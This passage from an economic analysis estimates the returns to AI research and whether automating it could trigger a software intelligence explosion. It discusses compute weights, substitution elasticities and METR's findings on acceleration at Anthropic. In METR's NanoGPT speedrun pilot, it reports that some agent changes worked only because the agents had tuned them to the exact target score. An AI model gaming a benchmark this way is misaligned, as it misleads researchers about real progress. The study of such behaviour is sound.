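If AI labour has a weight of 30%, leaving it out makes a true r of 1.2 appear as 1.31 and a true r of 0.8 appear as 0.74. The omission therefore exaggerates r's distance from 1 in either direction. This assumes that companies devote a constant amount of hardware to running AI researchers. If they devote more each year, as they now do, the omission also pushes the estimate up.

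Cunningham and colleagues avoid the omission in principle by averaging the growth rates of human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending, but they found no data on spending on AI researchers. The main evidence about the growth of this spending is OpenAI's statement, cited earlier, in the 9 July launch post *GPT-5.6* (2026) that the share of research compute going to internal AI coding systems grew 100-fold over six months.

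The implications of that figure depend heavily on the final share. In a spending-weighted average, an input that starts near zero has almost no weight at first and gains weight as it grows. Its weighted increases over the six months add up to roughly its final share of spending. If coding systems ended at 20% of research compute, and compute is two-thirds of research spending, they added about 0.13 log points to research input, or 0.26 at a yearly rate. This would lower Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r from 1 to about 0.8. If the systems ended at 1% of research compute, the estimate would barely change.

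Spending shares may also understate an input's contribution. Using them as weights assumes companies divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each input is equally useful. A company that increases its spending on one input 100-fold in half a year was probably spending far too little on it at the start.

Another approach is to estimate how much AI raises each researcher's output, but the results vary widely. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the note. Anthropic's survey put the gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of about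 1.55-fold, with low confidence.

If staff grew by 0.86 log points in a year and efficiency by 1.1, the ratio estimator would give 1.28. If AI also raised output per researcher 1.55-fold over that year, the estimate would fall to 0.85. A fourfold gain would instead lower it to 0.49. Both adjusted estimates could be too low, since progress takes time to catch up with a jump in research input.

Speeding up research also has a different effect from adding researchers. If every step of research, including experiments, ran four times as fast, progress would be four times as fast whatever the value of λ. With a λ of 0.4, the same gain would require 32 times as many researchers. In practice, experiments don't run faster when researchers work faster, so the real benefit is smaller. Redwood Research estimates that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

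### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

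METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

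The data include models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in the trend. That interpretation is harder to defend when the internal models are included.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

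Readers cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz says they cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled whether AI caused the acceleration.

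The redactions leave the output needed to estimate r but remove the input. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, tries to infer the missing input. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

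Cotra next assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed-up in algorithmic progress is the square root of the increase in labour. This implies 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster progress has also used up easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models.

An analyst cannot use the tenfold figure as data on research input, because Cotra derived it by assuming an exponent of 0.5 on labour. Estimating the exponent from that figure would mostly reproduce that assumption. Staff reports avoid this circularity but disagree with each other. If algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast and we ignore fishing-out, a 12-fold gain implies an exponent of 0.37 and a fourfold gain implies 0.66. A 1.55-fold gain implies 2.1, which would mean that either the reported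 gain is too low or something else contributed to the acceleration. The three figures also refer to different dates and models.

One year of faster progress does not show whether r is above 1, because a one-off increase in AI labour could produce it. Under the law of motion, research input must also keep growing twice as fast to hold growth at twice its old rate. If input previously grew by 0.86 log points a year on a balanced growth path, it would have to grow by 1.72 log points, or 5.6-fold, a year. Companies cannot easily hire people that fast, so AI labour would have to supply most of the difference.

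An analyst estimating the returns to human research could end the series before the acceleration, in about October 2025. Extending it to mid-2026 would be risky because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Ending the series early loses the most recent data and does not correct for the response of funding to progress before the cutoff.

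### How instruments separate cause from effect

An instrument is something that changes research input for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, and that affects progress in no other way. Suppose a new tax credit raises research input by 10% in some firms, and their rate of progress immediately rises by 4%. Dividing the log increase in the rate of progress by the log increase in research input gives a λ of about 0.4. The firms' other hiring may still respond to promising ideas, but that does not bias the estimate, which uses only the change caused by the credit.

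Estimating r also requires β, so the analyst has to follow the firms long enough to see how much of the extra growth fades.

Tax credits are a common instrument, and Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used them to study spillovers. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) used a 2008 British rule change that extended generous research tax relief to larger companies. It compared firms just below the new size limit with firms just above it, which were similar apart from their eligibility. The tax relief increased patenting for up to seven years, and firms with technology similar to the recipients' also innovated more.

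Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019). The NIH may give more money to promising areas of medicine, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would be misleading. However, its institutes fund applications in order of their ranking until the money runs out, and the ranking depends partly on which panel reviewed each application. Some research areas therefore received more money than others with applications of similar quality. Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies.

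*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates how federal research funding affects productivity across the US economy. It examines the reasons for major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies and uses the changes that were not responses to economic conditions. Increases in non-defence research funding raised productivity in the long run, with an implied return of 150 to 300%.

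None of these studies estimates r. Patents per dollar and rates of return depend on λ and β, but also on the size of existing research budgets and the value of the results. The studies do show that analysts can find changes in research input that progress did not cause, if they have many firms, research areas or decades of budgets to search.

Even with such data and decades of work by economists, the evidence on federal research spending, which is nearly $150 billion a year, has large gaps. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, writes that studies rarely establish rigorously what would have happened without a given investment, and that causal methods have mostly answered narrow questions.

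### Candidate instruments for AI

Erdil and colleagues had no usable instrument even for Stockfish, the software project with the best data. One might come from changes in the supply of computers that volunteers lend to run Stockfish's tests. If a volunteer with a lot of hardware withdrew it for personal reasons, testing would fall without any change in the engine's prospects. But if volunteers joined because the engine had started winning more games, their arrival would reflect progress and could not serve as an instrument.

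Chip export controls might provide a suitable shock for AI companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers but not for American ones. An analyst could compare algorithmic progress in the two countries before and after the change.

Export controls on chips affect progress in several ways besides the amount of research. They limit the compute available for training as well as for experiments, and some algorithmic gains appear only at large training scale. Scarce compute also gives developers a stronger reason to look for efficient algorithms. If Chinese efficiency improved faster after the controls for this reason, a simple comparison would suggest that less research input produces more progress, and the estimate of λ would be negative. Developers can also stockpile chips beforehand or rent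 compute abroad, so the true fall in input is uncertain. The timing of the controls may also depend on progress, because governments are more likely to restrict a technology that is advancing quickly.

Supply shortages caused by AI demand have a similar weakness as instruments, because they coincide with promising periods. An earthquake that stopped production at a chip factory would be a better candidate, since its timing is unrelated to algorithms. But it would affect all the leading companies at once, leaving few unaffected developers for comparison, and would reduce training compute along with research compute.

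Local opposition to data centres varies more from place to place. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. A town's decision on a project probably depends little on how promising the company's research is. The effect on research input is harder to establish, because the company may build elsewhere, rent capacity or take compute from its products to protect its research. If training compute falls too, local opposition fails as an instrument for the same reason as export controls.

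Instruments that change staff numbers avoid the problem with training compute. In years when the United States allocated skilled-worker visas by lottery, chance determined which applicants a company could employ there. Economists have used these lotteries to study hiring at other firms. But losing a few applicants would hardly change a large AI company's total research input, and the company might employ them in another country. Noise in measured progress would swamp the effect of such a small change.

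Changes in the relative price of compute and labour are instead useful for estimating how easily one can replace the other. For AI labour, unexpected outages of internal coding systems would come closer to meeting the requirements, because an outage removes AI labour while leaving staff and, in some cases, experiments in place. But most outages would end long before any effect on algorithmic efficiency became measurable, so a company would learn more by deliberately varying its teams' access to AI for longer periods.

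## Compute growth as a confounder

Compute has grown alongside both research input and software efficiency, so it can distort the estimated relationship between them. Companies use some of their compute for experiments, which makes it a research input. They also use some to train larger models, on which some algorithms work better. Analysts cannot observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from the part of AI progress that training compute does not explain.

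### Weighting compute and staff

To combine staff and experimental compute into one research input, an analyst must weight each. Cunningham and colleagues derive the weights by assuming that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do. In the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise, the company could get the same research for less by moving money from one to the other.

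Suppose a company spends $2 million on compute for every $1 million it spends on staff. Adding 1% to its compute costs twice as much as adding 1% to its staff, so it must also add twice as much research. The weight of each input is therefore its share of research spending, which gives the cost-share index:

g_I = Σ (share of research spending × growth rate of the input)

This requires that doubling every input doubles research input, which is harmless because λ already accounts for any diminishing returns to research input as a whole.

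Ho and Whitfill applied the index to OpenAI for 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. OpenAI's 2024 budget contained $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. A calculation that counted only research staff, but included their shares in the company and a broader range of research costs, gave about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 0.67. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points a year,

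g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, and so r = 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96

Using staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29, which is too high because compute grew faster than staff. For the same reason, Tadepalli's return of 1.07 for efficiency would fall to 0.80 with the combined index.

### When only labour can grow

An r of 0.96 is the return to expanding staff and experimental compute together. In a software intelligence explosion, the hardware is fixed and only research labour grows. If compute has a constant weight s, research input is the Cobb–Douglas function K^s · L^(1−s), where K is experimental compute and L is labour. This has the same form as the earlier combination of company and outside research, with fixed compute replacing fixed outside research, so progress accelerates only if (1 − s) · r is greater than 1. With a compute weight of two-thirds, this product is 0.32, and r would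 have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction puts all their central estimates below 1, including those based on paper counts. Their highest, 1.9 for language models, falls to 0.63.

Douglas and Verstyuk give compute a much lower weight of 0.20. They base it on US research and development organisations, which pay about 80% of their value added to employees. The table applies different weights to the OpenAI growth rates.

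| Source of the weight | Weight of compute | r | Return when only labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research organisations' payrolls | 0.20 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's salaries and research compute | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two OpenAI figures | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's research staff and wider costs | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The weight has little effect on r but a large effect on the return to labour alone. A weight of 0.20 is probably too low for a frontier AI company, because the payroll data cover research organisations of every kind.

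The true weight could also be higher than 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Yet a press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training. Both could be right if OpenAI counts many experiments as training in its accounts. If 90% of the $4 billion spent on research compute and training combined was for experiments, compute made up 84% of research spending, and the return to labour alone was about 0.15.

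Spending shares are also poor weights if a company cannot buy as much of an input as it wants. Suppose a company spends twice as much on compute as on staff, but good researchers are so hard to hire that an extra one is worth three times their pay. Labour's weight is then 0.6 instead of 0.33, and the return to labour alone doubles to 0.64. A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. AI companies appear to face both shortages, so it is unclear whether spending shares give labour too little weight or too much.

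A further objection is that a fixed stock of chips need not mean a fixed number of experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could keep speeding them up. If each doubling of A doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs grow with A and the threshold for r goes back to 1.

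However, the same assumption requires a new estimate of r. If efficiency gains also reduced the compute that past experiments needed, OpenAI's effective experimental compute grew by 2.4 log points a year (1.3 from spending and 1.1 from efficiency). Research input then grew by 1.88 log points a year, and r is 0.58, which is higher than 0.32 but still below 1. The two calculations always give the same answer on whether progress accelerates, because the first already included the reduction in compute per experiment as weaker fishing-out. The objection changes the conclusion only if efficiency gains will reduce the compute needed for experiments by more than they did in the past.

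### Whether researchers can replace compute

The Cobb–Douglas function keeps the weights constant however much the ratio of labour to compute grows, which is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is exactly 1.

If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. As automated labour grows, its weight approaches 1, so progress eventually accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the weight of compute approaches 1 instead, so extra labour eventually adds almost nothing and progress accelerates only if β is negative.

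Whitfill and Wu try to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from how companies responded to changing prices. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should buy much more compute per researcher when it becomes relatively cheaper. The basic regression is

ln(research compute/staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage/price of compute)

The data consist of 27 yearly observations of four AI companies. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from company accounts where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price per operation of the chips each company was probably using.

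Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of each company's training compute in every year. They based this ratio on the press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This version gives a σ of 2.58, which means companies would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. This suggests that the two inputs are good substitutes.

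The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. It replaces research compute with the ratio of research compute to training compute, which is proportional to the number of such experiments a company can run. This adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

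The results differ because the two versions use different prices. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought far more operations per employee, as they would if the inputs were substitutes. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models grew quickly. Compute's share of spending still grew, as it would if companies could not do without the experiments.

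Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
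| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the second version but less true of the first, where calculating compute prices differently moves σ below 1 and the estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. The standard errors are also unreliable with only four companies, and those of the main estimates roughly double when they allow for uncertainty in the data.

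The low σ in the second version is also weaker evidence than it looks. Because research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the regression. Moving it to one side leaves a regression of staff numbers on relative prices and training compute. A σ near 0 therefore means only that companies with the same training compute had similar staff numbers whatever the relative price. It gives no information about how many experiments they ran, because the assumption makes that number constant.

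Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time. The level of the ratio matters less, because if research compute was really nine times training compute throughout, the constant in the regression would change but σ would not.

Both versions also assume that each company had the cheapest mix of staff and compute for that year's prices. A company that doubles its staff every year has to pay for recruitment and training, and its managers may not be able to absorb people any faster. These adjustment costs make labour more expensive than its wage. If they rose as compute got cheaper, the true relative price of labour rose by more than the measured one, and the first estimate of σ is too high. For example, if the measured relative price doubled while the true one tripled, an estimated σ of 2.58 should be 1.63. Delays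 in obtaining chips would bias the estimate the other way, since they would have made compute effectively more expensive than its rental price.

Wages may also respond to the same discoveries that lead companies to use more compute. The local-wage instrument addresses this, but in the second version it only weakly predicts the price ratio, with an F-statistic of 9.9, just below the usual minimum of 10.

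How much σ matters depends on r. If r is 0.96, progress slows even if labour can replace compute completely. Using Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold yearly efficiency gain would raise r to 2.0. Progress would then eventually accelerate if σ is above 1, but not otherwise.

The definition of an experiment also affects r. If companies could run only a constant number of near-frontier experiments each year, growing compute added nothing to research input. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the return to labour alone is then 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, whatever the weight of compute. A σ near 0 is hard to reconcile with a constant number of experiments. Added staff would soon have contributed nothing, so efficiency could have kept growing, as it did, only if past gains did not slow further ones.

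### Algorithms that work better at scale

Compute growth can also raise measured efficiency without any new research. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this in their retraining experiments.

The researchers first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. Multiplying published gains can therefore overstate progress.

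The small-scale total rose to about 76-fold after adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. By contrast, the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million. They subtracted an estimate of the error that no model can avoid and fitted the remainder as a power of training compute, C. The remainder fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. According to the fitted curves, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each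 tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

A Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern version, so those refinements save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the effect of Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text grows at large scales. They calculated this effect from published formulas instead of training new models.

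Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to the total of about 3,360 mentioned earlier. Transformers and Chinchilla, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of this total on a log scale. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only 20-fold.

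The estimate of r therefore depends on the scale at which the analyst measures progress. From 2012 to 2023, a 3,360-fold gain equals 0.74 log points a year and a 20-fold gain equals 0.27. If research input grows by 1.15 log points a year, r is 0.64 at the large scale and 0.24 at the small one.

Measured efficiency can grow even when the algorithm stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their training compute, which rises at the historical rate. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Dividing the 63% rate by growth in research input gives an r of 0.42, even though the series involves no new discoveries. Counting this growth as progress makes r too high for a forecast that holds hardware fixed.

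These figures rely on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10^17 operations, whereas the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10^22. Keeping the measured results at 10^16 operations but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with r from 0.49 to 0.83. Researchers have also spent much more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

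Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results to estimate progress at constant compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Dividing each rate by the same growth in research input gives an r of 1.03 with growing compute and 0.56 with fixed compute. If only labour can grow, the fixed-compute figure falls to about 0.19. Nearly all the progress at constant compute came from the single switch to Transformers.

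The true dependence on scale may be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain increases with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Reinforcement learning may also need a minimum scale, because it reinforces a model's successful attempts at a task and very weak models rarely succeed. However, no study has measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and the retraining experiments cover only innovations up to 2023.

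Scale can also affect which algorithmic improvements researchers discover. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Researchers with fixed hardware might therefore miss some of the most valuable ideas because the gains look too small in the experiments they can run.

### Efficiency as a residual

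The usual way to estimate A is to assume that

capability = A · T

where T is training compute. Dividing capability by T then gives A. Efficiency is a residual, like total factor productivity in economics, because it includes every improvement that the analyst has not attributed to compute.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, further improvements have no effect until compute catches up.

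Suppose A and T both start at 1 and quadruple every year for three years. Training compute then stops growing, while algorithms continue to improve at the same rate.

| Year | T | A | Capability if A · T | Capability if min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 64 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 4,096 |

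Both equations fit the first three years perfectly. An analyst who used the first would find that efficiency grew by 1.39 log points a year. Research input grew by 1.15 log points a year, so r would be 1.2, above the usual threshold. Under the second equation, no amount of research could raise capability once compute stopped growing.

Gundlach and colleagues' results fall between what the two equations imply. The Transformer's advantage rises about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the first equation implies no change and the second can imply a tenfold rise.

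Observational data are poorly suited to showing whether the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, because later models also tend to be larger. Ho and colleagues tested whether better algorithms had changed the exponents that relate model size and data to performance. They concluded that any such effect was negligible and left it out of their main model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not analyse scale dependence because it had too few starting models across different amounts of compute.

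A related problem is that companies with better algorithms may choose larger or smaller training runs than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Parker Whitfill, 2025) shows how this biases estimates. The usual calculation divides the yearly improvement in performance at a fixed scale by the benefit of a larger dataset. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, a regression attributes some of their advantage to the data, so it overestimates the benefit of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, the errors are reversed.

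Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed avoid this problem. Compared with their results, the observational estimate of the benefit of data is about nine times too low. Applying the ninefold correction mentioned earlier, which is based on this gap, would reduce efficiency growth from 1.1 to 0.12 log points a year and r from 0.96 to about 0.11. This is a rough comparison of one parameter, but it shows how sensitive the residual is to the assumed effect of scale.

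Even if past progress depended on scale, research with fixed compute might not stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they would have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they could look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. Historical gains at small scale would then understate what a determined effort could achieve, so an estimate of r based on them would be too low.

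The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence for this, since contestants made training much faster while working on one small model, though some of their ideas came from existing research. Compute at the leading AI companies has grown throughout the period that researchers use to estimate r, so there is no record of how quickly their algorithms would improve without that growth.

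## Experiments and company data that could identify the parameter

AI companies could create the variation that historical records lack by giving some research teams more staff or compute than others and comparing their progress. If they choose those teams at random, promising projects are equally likely to fall in each group, so progress cannot have caused the difference in input. Other experiments would improve the measure of efficiency, and company records could replace many of the proxies for research input.

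### Random allocation of compute and staff

Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much software progress each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well. In the simplest version, one group of teams keeps its usual resources, a second gets twice the staff, a third gets twice the compute, and a fourth gets twice as much of both.

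Suppose research input is a Cobb–Douglas function of compute and staff, with a weight of s on compute. At first, doubling compute multiplies a team's rate of progress by 2^(λs), doubling staff multiplies it by 2^(λ(1−s)), and doubling both multiplies it by 2^λ. Researchers can therefore estimate λ from the teams with twice as much of both, and s from the other two groups. If λ is 0.5 and s is two-thirds, doubling compute makes progress 26% faster, doubling staff 12% and doubling both 41%.

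The same trial could show whether researchers can replace compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, the speed-up from adding both staff and compute equals the product of the speed-ups from adding each alone. If σ is below 1, the joint speed-up is larger than that product. But doubling is a weak test, because twice the staff would make progress about 10% faster if σ is 0.5 and 12% faster if it is 1. Ten times the staff would give speed-ups of 20% and 47%, but no company is likely to assign staff at random on that scale.

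A short trial provides much less information about β. Suppose each team works on its own code, efficiency initially grows at 1.1 log points a year, and λ and β are both 0.5. After six months, the teams with twice the resources have used up more of the easy ideas, and their lead in speed has shrunk from 41% to 30%. On a log scale, this change is a quarter of the initial speed-up, so detecting it as reliably as the speed-up would take about 16 times as many teams or a much longer trial.

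Teams in the same company also talk to each other, so the better-equipped teams' discoveries can reach the others. When they do, the gap between the groups narrows and the estimate of λ is too low. Forbidding teams to share discoveries would slow the company's research, and the trial would still measure the returns to one team rather than to the whole field.

### How many teams a trial would need

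The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The number of teams this takes is

teams per group = 15.7 · v/d²

where d is the logarithm of the speed-up and v is the variance in the logarithm of progress among teams with equal resources. The value of v for AI research is a guess. If a team one standard deviation above the average progresses twice as fast as an average team, v is 0.48.

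| Change in resources | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 and s = 2/3 | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the staff and compute | 41% | 63 |
| Twice the compute | 26% | 141 |
| Twice the staff | 12% | 565 |

The cheapest comparison, in the first row, would cost about $255 million. The trial would have 63 teams of three researchers and 63 teams of six, or 567 researchers in total. If each researcher works 1,000 hours in half a year at $150 an hour, a team of three costs $450,000 in pay and $900,000 in compute, and a team of six costs twice that. Pay at the leading companies is far above $150 an hour, so the real cost would be higher.

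Most of that money would still buy useful research. The real drawback for the company is that it would assign scarce chips and people at random for six months instead of relying on its managers' judgement.

Even this trial would estimate λ imprecisely. With 63 teams in each group, an estimate of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.85. Narrowing that to 0.4–0.6 would take about 770 teams per group, more than any AI company is likely to have.

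The experiment would need fewer teams if each worked under both conditions in turn, because consistent differences in speed between teams would then cancel out. If teams' results in the two periods have a correlation of 0.5, the same comparison needs 32 teams in total instead of 126. The weakness is that ideas from a period with plentiful compute can carry over into the next one.

### AI agents in place of researchers

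Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. An experimenter can give one group of runs ten times the AI labour and compute of another. If λ is 0.5, the larger runs would progress 3.2 times as fast. With the same v, six runs in each group would be enough. At $10,000 for an ordinary run and $100,000 for a large one, the trial would cost $660,000.

METR carried out a pilot for such experiments in July 2026, using the NanoGPT speedrun. METR gave six AI models one run each, starting from the 78th record, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and its experiments.

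METR then compared each agent with human contestants by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves a larger improvement, and above it people do. METR used its estimate that a 1% improvement takes people 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which METR equates to one or two typical human contributions. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact target score.

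The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR shows by varying it.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These figures also show how quickly the agents ran out of ideas. At the horizon, the agent's gain equals what people would have achieved for the same money, so GPT-5.5 had gained 0.92% after spending $2,300 and only 0.94% after $9,400. Fishing-out in the law of motion cannot explain this slowdown, because with a β of 1, a 1% rise in efficiency slows further progress by only about 1%, whereas here progress almost stopped.

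A better explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon exhausts them. Cunningham and colleagues call this the "apple-picking model" and count it among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. Under this model, a slowdown within one agent's run reflects that agent's limits, and an analyst estimating r who treats it as β will get a value of β that is far too high.

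Experimenters could also estimate β by starting identical agents from different points in the speedrun's history. The 12th record took about 5 minutes, so the code behind the 78th is about 3.5 times as efficient. With the same budget, agents starting from the 12th record's code should progress about 1.9 times as fast as those starting from the 78th's if β is 0.5, and about 3.5 times as fast if β is 1.

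METR tried runs from the 12th record but left them out of its main results because the agents appeared to know what came next. One agent wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from a later record. Such knowledge makes early progress look too easy, so it would push the estimate of β up and the estimate of r down. Avoiding this bias requires a problem whose later solutions are missing from the training data, such as a company's private code.

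The pilot also had only one run per model, so METR could not measure how much results vary between identical runs, and v is still unknown for agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to waste them. METR also tested only agents working alone, whereas most AI research now combines people and AI.

### Trials of AI assistance

Another kind of trial would give human researchers AI models of different capability. It would show how much research effort rises with capability, which determines how high r has to be for acceleration, but it would not estimate r itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this kind because existing studies of AI's benefits do not relate those benefits to a measured gain in capability.

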